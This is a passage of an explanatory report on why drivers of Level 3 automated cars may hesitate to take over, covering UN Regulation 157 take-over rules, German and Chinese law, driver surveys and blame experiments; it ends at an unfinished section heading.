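# Why drivers of Level 3 automated cars hesitate to take over, and what late intervention costs

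## What a Level 3 driver is asked to do

In Level 3, or conditional driving automation, the car does all the driving within set limits, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road. The limits usually concern the type of road, the speed and the weather. When the car nears one of these limits, or a part fails, the car signals the driver to resume control. This signal is called a take-over request, and the driver's return to manual control is called a takeover. Drivers can also take over without a request, for example when they see a hazard that the car doesn't seem to be responding to. Level 3 cars are still rare. Honda put the first one on sale in Japan in 2021, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a Virginia Tech review by Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025).

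Safety researchers worry that in the few seconds around a takeover, a driver may act late, steer badly, or do nothing despite believing that a driver should brake. It is unclear whether drivers hold back like this, because in some experiments drivers intervened too readily, and in others the car did better alone. Any answer depends on what the driver had to do, which differs sharply between levels of automation.

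### Who watches and who acts

The levels come from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on any road). J3016 defines each level by the roles of the human user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle (SAE International, 2018).

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, at all times | The driver, at once |
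| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car, within its limits; the driver after a request or an evident failure |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car, which brings itself to a safe stop |

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, so it can feel much like a Level 3 car, but the driver's duties are quite different. According to the J3016 role table, reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation* by the law firm publication Simmons Wavelength, the Level 2 driver performs the entire driving task immediately "whenever required or desired". The United Nations regulation on driver assistance likewise leaves responsibility with the driver, since these systems never take over the whole task. Carmakers sometimes advertise a "Level 2-plus" in between, but one of the drafters of J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that no such thing exists, because the person in the seat either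 has to supervise or does not.

This matters when reading the research, much of which used Level 2 cars. A Level 2 driver who misses a stopped lorry has failed to watch the road, but a Level 3 driver who misses it while reading may have done nothing wrong, because the car was responsible for avoiding it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes crash avoidance in the automation's function from Level 3 upwards.

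At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. Germany's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2026) requires a driverless car to detect its own limits and, when it reaches one, stop in the safest place it can with its hazard lights on.

An automation's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including roads, speeds and weather. The main international rule for Level 3 cars, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), covers automated lane keeping and limits its domain to speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

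### One takeover, step by step

FAME's online glossary entry *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces an example from J3016. A Level 3 car is driving itself in congested motorway traffic. Because of a serious crash ahead, emergency crews are directing all traffic off at the exit. The car issues a take-over request, and the person in the driver's seat must then take over driving.

Under United Nations Regulation 157, a request to take over must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop at the same moment, but one on the driver's phone keeps playing. The driver looks up at the road and puts both hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal. The automation may switch off if the driver is holding the wheel and the car's sensors confirm that the driver is paying attention. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to count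 as paying attention.

The regulation tests whether drivers are holding the wheel and where they are looking, but their understanding of the traffic is harder to test and can lag behind. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu's (2020) dissertation at Delft University of Technology, cites earlier experiments in which drivers grabbed the wheel quickly while their picture of the traffic was still poor. Lu then measured how long that picture takes to form. Thirty-four people watched clips of simulated traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the cars they had seen on a diagram. Their sense of how many cars were around them improved with viewing time and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

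The driver must also choose what to do. In another of Lu's experiments, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill, and had to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and not intervening. With 9 seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes. Nobody in either experiment was driving or had anything to do except watch, so the figures are not takeover times, which simulator studies measure. They do suggest that a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know how to respond.

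The driver can start the manoeuvre only after that. In the example, the manoeuvre means slowing down, finding a gap and following the crews' signals to the exit.

If the driver instead does nothing, the car keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. Within 4 seconds of the start of the request, the warning must become more intense and include a vibration. No sooner than 10 seconds after the request began, the car may start a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a stop or another safe state. Under United Nations Regulation 157, it switches on the hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². It stops on the hard shoulder if it can get there safely, and otherwise in its own lane. The driver can still take over at any point during the manoeuvre. After the manoeuvre ends, the automation stays off until someone restarts the car.

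A car that holds 130 km/h for the whole 10 seconds travels about 360 metres, then roughly another 160 metres as it brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². Stopping in a live motorway lane is also dangerous because of the traffic behind. The minimal risk manoeuvre is therefore a poor substitute for a competent takeover, though much better than the car giving up control.

The regulation requires the car to wait 10 seconds after the request before it starts to stop by itself, unless there is a severe failure. Writers on the subject often describe the 10 seconds less precisely, as time the driver is sure to have, and Hua and colleagues describe them as a required minimum for the transition. The time budget, meaning the time between the request and the collision or system limit, can be shorter or longer. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the request must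 come early enough for the car to stop before it. For an unforeseen event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must make the request when it detects the event, and the regulation sets no number of seconds. Hua and colleagues find no generally accepted figure for a safe takeover time. They think 10 seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity but may not be after an absorbing one, or in complicated traffic.

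### Three decisions that look alike

Different decisions lead drivers to take over, although all takeovers look similar from outside the car because the driver starts to steer or brake. Studies that mix these different kinds of takeover are hard to interpret.

The driver's simplest task is to take over when the car requests it. The request leaves little doubt about whether to act, so the driver mainly has to decide how quickly to respond and what to do with the controls. A driver who responds late may have been absorbed in a film or slow to understand the scene, neither of which is reluctance.

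When a hazard appears and the car issues no takeover request, the driver must first notice the hazard, although a Level 3 driver has no general obligation to watch the road. The driver must then guess whether the car has detected the hazard and will brake in time, or has failed silently, meaning that the automation has made an error without warning. If drivers are reluctant to intervene, their reluctance should be clearest here, because nothing compels them to act and a needless intervention may cause problems of its own.

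Under United Nations Regulation 157, a driver who presses the brake without holding the wheel slows the car if they brake harder than the automation does. The automation keeps steering, and pressing the pedal triggers a take-over request. Braking switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel.

Sometimes the car is already responding to a hazard, and the driver must decide whether to override it. For example, the car may have begun to brake hard behind a vehicle that cut in. The driver might brake harder still, which could help, or swerve into a lane that the car's sensors show is occupied. Under the United Nations text, a driver can override the system at any time, but during an emergency manoeuvre the car may delay switching itself off until the danger of collision has passed. It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input that would itself cause an imminent collision.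 The drafters evidently thought that some interventions make things worse. A driver who does nothing in this case may be showing good judgement, which an experimenter who records only "no takeover" will miss.

Lu proposed a more formal classification, which sorts changes of control by whether the change is necessary, who starts it, and who is in control afterwards. It separates takeovers started by the automation from those started by the driver, and divides the driver's into optional and mandatory. This last distinction is useful for the law, as discussed below. However, the classification omits whether the car was already responding to the hazard, so a driver who overrides a braking car and a driver who steps in when the car has not detected the hazard can fall into the same category.

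### What the rules require of the driver

J3016 defines terms but is not binding. It calls the person in a Level 3 driver's seat the fallback-ready user. According to the 2021 definition, as given in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), this person is qualified and able to drive, and is receptive both to a request from the automation and to an evident vehicle failure that affects the driving. ("DDT" stands for dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving.) A burst tyre would be an example of an evident failure, and the driver should react to it even if no request sounds. If the sensors miss a stationary van, however, the vehicle has no evident fault, and the definition does not require the driver to watch for the van. A related standards entry, Standardland's *Level 3 ADS*, notes that the user can also intervene for "other reasons", so a driver may act on a hazard but is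 not obliged to.

United Nations Regulation 157 binds manufacturers and expressly leaves the rules on driver behaviour to others. It affects drivers indirectly, through its requirements for the car. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver unbuckles, or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues a take-over request. These checks establish that the driver is awake and in position, but do not require the driver to have been following the traffic.

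China has taken a similar route with GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standard was issued on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The industry ministry published it on 4 August (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). The automation must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver, and a Level 3 system must also monitor the driver's ability to take over. Under a February draft described by Internet Info Agency (2026), the driver was expected to respond promptly to a request, and the car was expected to reduce the risk by itself if the driver did not. A separate bill, still a draft as of late November 2026, would revise China's road traffic law to make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences that occur while the automation is active.

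Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in the current text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, allows drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls while the automation drives. They must remain ready to perceive, so that they can meet their duty to take over at any time. They must resume control without delay when the system requests it. They must also do so without a request when they recognise, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the intended use of the automation no longer hold.

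Under German law, a driver must sometimes act without being asked, and "I didn't notice" is no excuse if the circumstances were obvious. The law thus requires what Lu calls a mandatory driver-initiated takeover. But the duty does not cover every danger. If thick fog closes in and the manufacturer has excluded use in fog, the duty clearly applies. If a stationary van is ahead on a clear day, inside the operational design domain, the conditions for intended use seem to hold and the car ought to cope. One could argue that a car visibly about to hit the van is no longer being used as intended, but the law's wording does not settle this.

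Before the rule became law in 2017, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver, in an opinion included in the Bundestag's papers. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by contrast, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency treats a car as driving itself only if no individual needs to monitor it, and expects cars with a Regulation 157 approval to pass that test.

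The international rules are still changing. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) received the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It will count as adopted unless objections within six months prevent it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with the European Transport Safety Council, already want to tighten its handover procedure. Their proposals, listed for October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), ask that the driver's other activities stop as soon as the handover begins, and that the car fall back to a safe state if too little time remains for a handover.

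### What a driver would do and what a driver should do

The law specifies what a driver must do, but to find out whether drivers hold back, researchers need to know what a person would do and what that same person thinks is best.

For example, a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a broken-down van is blocking the lane 200 metres ahead. The car has not slowed or issued a takeover request. Its time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, is about 7 seconds. The driver's preferred action is what they say they would do in this situation, and their perceived optimal action is what they say would be best for a driver to do.

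Someone who answers "wait" to the first question and "brake" to the second is reluctant in the sense meant here, because they would hold back from doing what they think a driver should do. Someone who answers "wait" to both is not reluctant, although they may be trusting the car too much. The opposite mismatch can also occur, where someone would grab the wheel despite thinking it wiser to leave the car alone.

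The word "perceived" matters because the driver can be wrong. United Nations Regulation 157 requires a car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the automation operates. From 100 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes a little under 100 metres. A car that has not slowed by 200 metres from the van may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and not yet needed to brake.

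## Surveys of what people would do and what they think a driver should do

The most direct test of reluctance would ask the same people both what they would do about the broken-down van and what a driver should do. There is little evidence of this kind. The closest surveys either ask only what people would do, or ask both questions about everyday traffic rather than a hazard. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) scores gains and losses, so it belongs with the decision models below, although its title suggests a similar comparison. Surveys therefore don't establish a general gap between what drivers would do and what they think is best. They show when people say they would take over, and some results count against particular explanations of reluctance.

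### Who is in danger

The most detailed survey about an emergency in a Level 3 car comes from Seoul. For *Willingness to take responsibility*, Ju and Kim (2024) recruited 500 students from five universities. Half watched videos of a simulated drive, and the other half read a description.

In the survey's scenario, the car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a fork in a rural road. The right-hand road leads off a cliff, and a group of pedestrians is blocking the left-hand one. It is too late to brake. The car announces that it will go right, which will kill the driver and spare the pedestrians. Respondents answered the question "What would you do if you were the driver?" by choosing to leave the car in charge, take over and go left, or take over and go right. They answered again for a car that was going to go left, into the pedestrians.

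The car never issues a take-over request in this scenario. It has already responded to the danger and announced its plan, so the driver is deciding whether to override it.

When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% of people said they would take over, compared with 59.4% when it was going to hit the pedestrians. The videos and the written description produced similar results. Among people whose own choice of road matched the car's, Ju and Kim found that 77.4% would take over if the car was heading off the cliff, but only 34.3% if it was heading for the pedestrians.

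Together, these percentages imply how many of the 500 people gave each answer:

| Answer | Car heading off the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the car in charge | 59 (12%) | 203 (41%) |
| Take over but keep to the car's path | 202 (40%) | 106 (21%) |
| Take over and switch to the other path | 239 (48%) | 191 (38%) |

Ju and Kim conclude that self-preservation makes people take over, and that people who are safe prefer to leave the responsibility to the car. Self-preservation could explain the 239 people who would steer away from the cliff and into the pedestrians, but not the 202 who would take over and then drive off the cliff, as the car was about to do anyway. Perhaps they didn't trust the car to carry out its plan, or felt that a person should make such a decision. The second possibility is consistent with earlier research, cited by Ju and Kim, showing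 that people dislike machines making moral decisions.

There is also a problem with the 34.3%, because the calculation treats everyone who left the car in charge as agreeing with its path, but the survey didn't ask them which path they thought was right. Some of the 203 people who let the car hit the pedestrians may have believed that a driver ought to steer away. They would be reluctant in the sense that matters here, but we can't tell them apart from people who approved of the car's path.

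Ju and Kim also asked people whether, in an emergency, they would want a car they had bought to give control to the driver or to the automation. Of the 203 respondents, 173 (85%) chose the driver. They wanted drivers to have control in emergencies, yet would not take control in the one described in the survey. This might be reluctance, but people can want the option of taking over without thinking it best to do so every time.

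The people in this survey were also unlike most drivers. Their average age was 23, and 146 of the 500 had no driving licence. Everyone answered the cliff question first, which may have influenced their second answer. The scenario also ruled out braking, which most drivers would try first.

During training, the video group had watched the car drive off the cliff to avoid some rocks, although it could have used a small gap. This gave them another reason to distrust the car, but the group that only read the description gave much the same answers, so the clip probably made little difference.

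Ju and Kim suggest that cars should tell drivers about a planned manoeuvre only when it threatens the driver's own safety, so that drivers are less inclined to leave the decision to the car. This assumes that more takeovers would be better. Their survey can't support that assumption, because somebody dies in the scenario whether or not the driver takes over. Withholding the plan at other times would also deprive drivers of information they need to judge whether the car is making a mistake.

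### Bad weather, difficult roads and trust

Most reasons to take over are ordinary ones, and Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 277 drivers about such conditions in *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*. The drivers were waiting at car maintenance shops in Hefei in October and November 2018. None had driven or ridden in a Level 3 car, so they first watched a 28-second video of an automated car, which included two clips of it avoiding a collision.

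The drivers then rated how much they agreed with statements that they would be willing to take over in various circumstances, such as when they were upset. The final version had 22 statements in four groups. The average ratings, where 5 means most willing to take over, were 4.08 for bad weather, 3.80 for difficult roads such as roadworks, 2.99 when the driver was in a bad state, and 2.68 when the driver was in a good mood.

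The answers show little sign of general reluctance, since people said they would readily take over in heavy rain or snow. But this is weak evidence about what they would do with only a few seconds to decide whether the car has detected a van. A driver who takes over in heavy rain may have plenty of time, and the rain may put the car outside its operational design domain, in which case the car should be handing back control.

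The survey's more useful finding is that drivers who trusted automated cars more were less willing to take over in bad weather (a correlation of −0.32) and on difficult roads (−0.25). Feng and colleagues found no clear relationship when the driver was in a bad state. They suggest that people then take over or hand over for other reasons, such as wanting to relax.

Researchers need to ask people what they think a driver should do, as well as what they would do, to distinguish drivers who leave the car in charge because they trust it from those who hold back against their own judgement. Both will act late if the car has failed to detect the van. Drivers who trust the car need to understand its limits better, but that wouldn't help those who already believe a driver should brake.

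Willingness to take over when in a bad state also varied with age. Drivers aged 20 or under were the least willing, averaging 2.46, compared with 3.34 for those aged 31 to 40. In bad weather and on difficult roads, the differences between age groups were small enough to be due to chance.

### Overriding a car that people think is behaving properly

In a German survey about automation from Level 3 upwards, the mismatch was towards willingness to take over. Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024), in *Law and order*, showed 49 people three short videos from inside an automated car that was obeying the law.

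In the parking video, the passenger wants to pick up a friend standing where stopping is forbidden, but the car drives on to a car park 100 metres away. In the speeding video, the car keeps to the 60 km/h limit while others overtake it. In the distance video, the car leaves the required gap to the car in front, and other drivers keep pushing into it.

After each video, people said how the vehicle should behave, how they would behave if driving manually, and whether they would want to take over.

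| Video | Wanted the car to behave differently | Would drive differently themselves | Would take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 17 of 49 | 37 of 49 | About three-quarters |
| Speeding | 10 of 49 | 32 of 49 | At least half |
| Distance | 12 of 49 | 35 of 49 | At least half |

Most of those who would drive differently said they would break the rule, for example by stopping for the friend or matching the speed of the other cars.

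Many people gave conflicting answers. For the speeding video, at least 25 people said they would take over, but only 10 wanted the car to behave differently, so at least 15 would override a car that they thought was behaving as it should. Stampf and colleagues suggest that people want to keep the responsibility for breaking traffic rules. People may think it is acceptable for a person to stop briefly for a friend, but not for a carmaker to build a car that does so.

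The survey shows that people can approve of what an automated car is doing and still want to take over, so a takeover doesn't necessarily reflect distrust. It doesn't show that drivers intervene too readily in hazards, because the conflicts in the videos were over convenience. Nobody was about to crash, and respondents had plenty of time to understand what was happening. The survey also asked what the car should do, rather than what a driver should do.

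### Asking about "you" and asking about "a driver"

Any study of reluctance has to compare people's answers about themselves with their answers about drivers in general. These answers may differ for reasons unrelated to takeovers.

Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, tested this kind of change in wording with 430 Czech respondents, who answered online between June 2015 and April 2016. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of two versions of a dilemma. In the first-person version, they imagined sitting in a self-driving car about to have an accident. In the third-person version, they imagined voting on whether all such cars should kill their passengers or pedestrians in the same situation. Zackova and Romportl concluded that the third-person version was less biased and recommended it for public debates about the technology.

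This is only an analogy for takeovers, because the people in the dilemma had no controls to use. The voting version also took people out of danger and turned a single decision into a general rule, so any difference in answers could come from self-interest as well as the wording. A cleaner comparison would keep the van, the speed and the danger the same and change only whether the driver is "you" or someone else.

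The more biased question is sometimes the better one. A researcher trying to predict what drivers will do needs answers that reflect their interests, because drivers will act on them, whereas someone designing a law may want people to set those interests aside.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison between groups, but it can't show whether any one person would give two different answers. Researchers studying reluctance therefore have to ask the same people both questions. However, someone who has just said that a driver should brake may feel obliged to say that they would brake too. Randomizing the order of the questions would at least show whether this happens.

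There is good evidence of a mismatch like this in car buying. According to Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly approved of cars that would minimise deaths, even by sacrificing their own passengers, but were much less willing to buy one themselves. This shows that what people think is right can differ from what they would choose when their own life is at stake, although a driver with a van ahead faces a different decision from a car buyer.

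The word "should" also causes problems in these surveys. Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities* (2020) reports a 2017 survey in which 1,252 Americans and 500 South Koreans considered a car that brakes automatically to avoid a collision. The question was "Should a driver be able to override this automation feature", even at a higher risk of a collision. Among Americans, 49% said yes; among South Koreans, 36% said yes and 39% didn't know. For a car that moves by itself to avoid being hit from behind, 49% of Americans and 43% of South Koreans said yes.

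The survey presented these features as building blocks of Level 3, although emergency braking was already available in ordinary cars. More importantly, the question was about what drivers should be allowed to do. Someone may believe that drivers have a right to override the brakes and also that doing so would be foolish, so these answers don't show what people think is the best action.

Many drivers also seem to want to know about an emergency but prefer that the car deal with it. Ju and Kim cite a 2020 study by Park, Moore and Sirkin in which 94% of drivers wanted the car to alert them to an emergency, but only 64% wanted it to ask them to approve its decision or to take control.

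### Competing explanations for a gap

Even if a well-designed survey found that many people would wait when they thought a driver should brake, there would be several possible reasons. The existing surveys give some idea of which ones are plausible.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. In a Level 3 car, leaving the automation in charge is a way of not acting, so a driver with this bias might let it continue for fear of causing a crash by taking over.

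Kahl describes an experiment in which Meder and colleagues analysed answers from 872 people about a car that suddenly meets a pedestrian. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, there is a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that it will kill the pedestrian. If it swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but may hit a bystander. When the risk was 50% either way, neither option was better for minimising deaths, but more people wanted the car to stay in its lane than to swerve. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, people wanted an automated car to stay in its lane even with an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, but they didn't want the same of a human driver.

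People may prefer braking to swerving because they favor a default, here staying in the lane, and judge a departure from it more harshly. But the car brakes as it stays in its lane, so the choice isn't purely between acting and not acting. Braking also gives more precise control than swerving, which is a practical reason to prefer it. And if a Level 3 car hasn't detected a van, its driver has to intervene to brake, so a preference for braking over swerving can't show that this driver would prefer to do nothing.

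Ju and Kim's survey offers a second way to look for omission bias, because the same people chose between the same two outcomes with the car on different initial courses. When the car was heading off the cliff, 239 people chose to take over and hit the pedestrians. When it was already heading for the pedestrians, 309 people chose to hit them, either by leaving the car in control or by taking over and staying on its path. So 70 more people, an increase of 14 percentage points, chose this outcome when it didn't require them to change the car's course.

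Omission bias would predict this result, although the fixed order of the questions may also have contributed. The bias can't be a general preference for doing nothing, since 88.2% of respondents said they would take over when their own lives were at risk.

Omission bias creates the gap that defines reluctance only if it affects people's own choices more than their advice to others. If they think waiting is better for everybody, they will answer "wait" both when asked what they would do and when asked what a driver should do. None of these surveys tested whether the effect on people's own choices is stronger.

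Self-interest could more directly create a gap between what people would do and what they think a driver should do. Someone might believe that a driver should steer away from pedestrians but be unwilling to die doing it. In Ju and Kim's survey, 182 of the 203 people who would let the car hit the pedestrians wanted automated cars always to put the driver's safety first, compared with 167 of the 297 who would take over. This suggests that many in the first group approved of the car's plan rather than lacking the nerve to change it.

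In the van case, however, a driver who fails to brake may be killed, so self-interest should make them more willing to act. Self-interest would better explain holding back when the danger falls on someone else, such as a cyclist whom the driver could avoid only by swerving towards a barrier.

Drivers may also want to avoid responsibility, which is how Ju and Kim favour explaining why people leave the car in charge when they are safe. Their results provide little support for this. When asked who would be responsible for an accident that arose from a disagreement between the driver and the car, 56% of those who let the car hit the pedestrians said the driver, as did 52% of those who would take over, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the question measured a general opinion about responsibility, and drivers might still fear blame in the moment. Doing nothing may not protect them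 from blame. In the Level 2 study *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid.

Another possibility is that people think a competent driver should steer round the van, but don't feel competent enough to try it themselves. If so, more confident drivers should be more willing to take over. Feng and colleagues found almost no correlation between confidence and willingness to take over, either in bad weather (0.06) or on difficult roads (−0.05). Confident drivers trusted automated cars slightly more, which would make them slightly less willing to take over. At one point in their discussion, Feng and colleagues say that confident drivers have a greater intention to be in control, but their figures don't support this.

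These figures are a poor test of whether doubt about skill makes drivers hold back in an emergency, so it remains a possible reason. The questions about confidence covered everyday tasks such as parking and driving at night, and a person can be good at parking but doubt that they could take over at 100 km/h after watching a film. Several of the published averages are also above 7, the stated top of the scale, so there is an error somewhere in the reporting of this measure.

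Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is harder to rule out. Stampf and colleagues warn that it may have affected what people told them about breaking traffic rules. If so, even more people might stop illegally for a friend than said they would. In a survey about hazards, the answer that looks good is usually what a driver ought to do, so the bias would lead people to overstate their willingness to brake and make reluctance look rarer than it is. Some of the 191 people who told Ju and Kim that they would take over and drive off a cliff to save strangers might not do it.

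Finally, wording alone can produce a gap. "Willing to take over" might mean that a person would agree to drive if the car asked, or that they would take the wheel unprompted. "Want to take over" describes a wish, which someone might not act on, and "should be able to override" describes a right. A researcher who compared willingness in one survey with "should" in another could find a large gap even if no driver hesitated. Even within one survey, the answers to two questions are comparable only if both questions are about the same person, action and moment. The German survey doesn't meet this condition, because one question was about the car's behaviour and the other was about taking control of it.

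### From answers to behaviour

Respondents in all these surveys were told what was happening. Ju and Kim's students knew where each road led, which way the car would go, who would die, and that braking was useless. A driver who looks up from a phone knows none of this. The people in Lu's experiment sometimes chose the wrong response even after watching for several seconds.

The survey questions therefore leave out the uncertainty that might make a driver hesitate. A driver approaching the van who waits another second to see what the car does may be choosing sensibly, or may be using up the time needed to stop. To study that decision, a survey would have to leave unclear what the car will do and ask whether and when the driver would step in.

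The surveys have no useful data on timing. Ju and Kim set no time limit for answering, so a student could spend a minute on a decision that a driver in the scenario would have only seconds to make. The survey measured only whether people would take over, so it can't distinguish someone who would act at once from someone who would hesitate until it was too late. Their paper still presents the results as a way to prevent drivers from deliberately taking over late. Ju and Kim expect a gap between their results and real driving.

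Some evidence suggests that stated intentions carry over into behaviour when nothing dangerous is happening. Stampf and colleagues followed their survey with a virtual-reality experiment in which they told 30 people to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. People were again inclined to override the car and stop illegally. This was an easy test of whether people do as they say, because participants were following an instruction and could make their request just by speaking to the car.

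A small experiment in a real vehicle was less encouraging. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) observed 12 people doing other activities in an automated car and found that their attitudes towards automated driving didn't affect how they intervened or where they looked. They warn that studies without field tests may be unreliable guides to behaviour. With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship, and a general attitude is a weaker predictor than a person's answer about a specific hazard. Still, the result is a reason not to treat these survey percentages as forecasts of how many drivers would take over on a motorway.

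## Experiments on who is blamed when a driver does not intervene

The surveys above mostly asked people about themselves. Experiments on blame describe a crash and ask who was responsible, which gives some idea of what people expect of other drivers. They don't directly measure what people think the best action is, because someone can think a driver should have braked and still forgive them for not braking. Blame may also influence what drivers do, since a driver who fears it might take over sooner, or might leave the car alone to avoid being the one who caused the crash.

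Most of these experiments describe a car that the driver must supervise, so their results are about Level 2, even where the researchers use another label.

### A driver who fails to take over in time

For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Everyone read about a driver called Robyn, whose Level 2 car had driven well for a long time until it met a situation it couldn't handle. The car asked Robyn to take over immediately, but Robyn did not, and the car crashed.

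Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn would be of the situation, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident.

Participants understood that distraction makes a takeover harder. The published regression implies that they rated Robyn's awareness at about 81 when Robyn was watching the road and 34 when distracted, and Robyn's ability to take control at about 75 and 41. But people who thought Robyn less able to avoid the crash did not hold Robyn any less responsible. In the regression, the car scored about 65 points below the driver on responsibility, and the manufacturer about 56 points below. Neither received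 more blame when Robyn was less able to act.

Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should be no greater than their ability to prevent the crash, and they call the excess blame a culpability gap. This standard is debatable, since 41 points of ability and 41 points of responsibility are not amounts of the same thing. People also don't normally excuse drivers who have made themselves less able to drive, for example by drinking. Somebody who reads the news in a Level 2 car has neglected their main remaining duty.

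The argument for a culpability gap is stronger when the driver, Robyn, daydreams than when Robyn reads the news, because nobody chooses to daydream and hours of supervising a car that drives well make it likely. Yet participants blamed Robyn about equally in both cases. The wording of the question may partly explain this. It asked who was "responsible", which people could have taken to mean whose job it was to prevent the crash.

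The version in which Robyn was watching the road is the most relevant to reluctance to take over. The regression implies that Robyn still received a responsibility rating of roughly 70, although distracted drivers were blamed somewhat more. The story doesn't explain why an attentive driver failed to take over, so participants may have imagined hesitation, clumsy steering or too little time.

Many participants explained their ratings by saying that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to use it, or should have known what the manual required. A few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and they blamed Robyn less. Most participants had little experience of the task they were judging, as 137 had never driven a partially automated car and another 64 rarely did.

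### Missed interventions and wrong overrides

Beckers and colleagues studied only drivers who failed to act. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) also asked about drivers who intervened when they should not have. They ran two experiments with US participants, 779 in May 2017 and 786 that September.

In the main story, a self-driving car carries a man called Hank along a mountain road. In the missed intervention version, a pedestrian is walking in the car's lane and the brakes fail. The car could swerve into an empty lane but stays on course. Hank could override it but decides not to, and the pedestrian dies. In the wrong override version, the pedestrian is in the other lane and the car would pass him safely, but Hank overrides it and steers into the pedestrian.

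Participants rated how blameworthy Hank and the car were, and how much each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100. In the May experiment, some people rated the manufacturer instead of the car. The table gives the averages across both questions.

| What happened | Hank, May | Car or manufacturer, May | Hank, September | Car, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention | 70 | 60 | 73 | 57 |
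| Wrong override | 83 | 22 | 87 | 16 |

When the driver, Hank, wrongly overrode the car, he had made the only mistake, and people put nearly all the blame on him. When he failed to correct the car's mistake, they blamed both him and the car, but blamed him more. Awad and colleagues label this car Level 3 in a diagram and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example. But in the September experiment they described the human's job as monitoring the car and correcting its errors, which is what a Level 2 driver does.

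People also blamed the human more when the roles were reversed. When Hank was driving and the car failed to correct his mistake, he scored 78 in the September experiment and the car scored 53. But when the car wrongly overrode Hank, it scored 84 and he scored 19, so the results don't reflect a general leniency towards machines. The car or its manufacturer scored 60 when Hank could have corrected the car's mistake but didn't, and 76 when a fully autonomous car made the same mistake and its passenger could not intervene.

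*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021) supports this interpretation. In one experiment, 198 people read six stories about crashes caused by a driver's mistake and blamed machine drivers more than human drivers. A machine therefore seems to escape some blame when a human could have corrected it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame for a system they have little control over.

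The work by Awad and colleagues later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with almost 5,000 respondents according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* (2019). As before, people blamed whoever made the only mistake, and blamed the human more than the machine when both made one.

However, the pattern depends on people agreeing about what the driver should have done. In another experiment, with 973 participants, Awad and colleagues replaced the clear mistakes with a choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Hank scored only 42 for letting the car hit five people and 38 for overriding it and hitting five instead of one. Blame for humans and machines did not reliably differ. Ju and Kim's cliff scenario is a similar dilemma, so it may be a poor guide to blame in ordinary hazards, where most people would agree that the car should not hit the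 van.

### Whether fear of blame favours waiting

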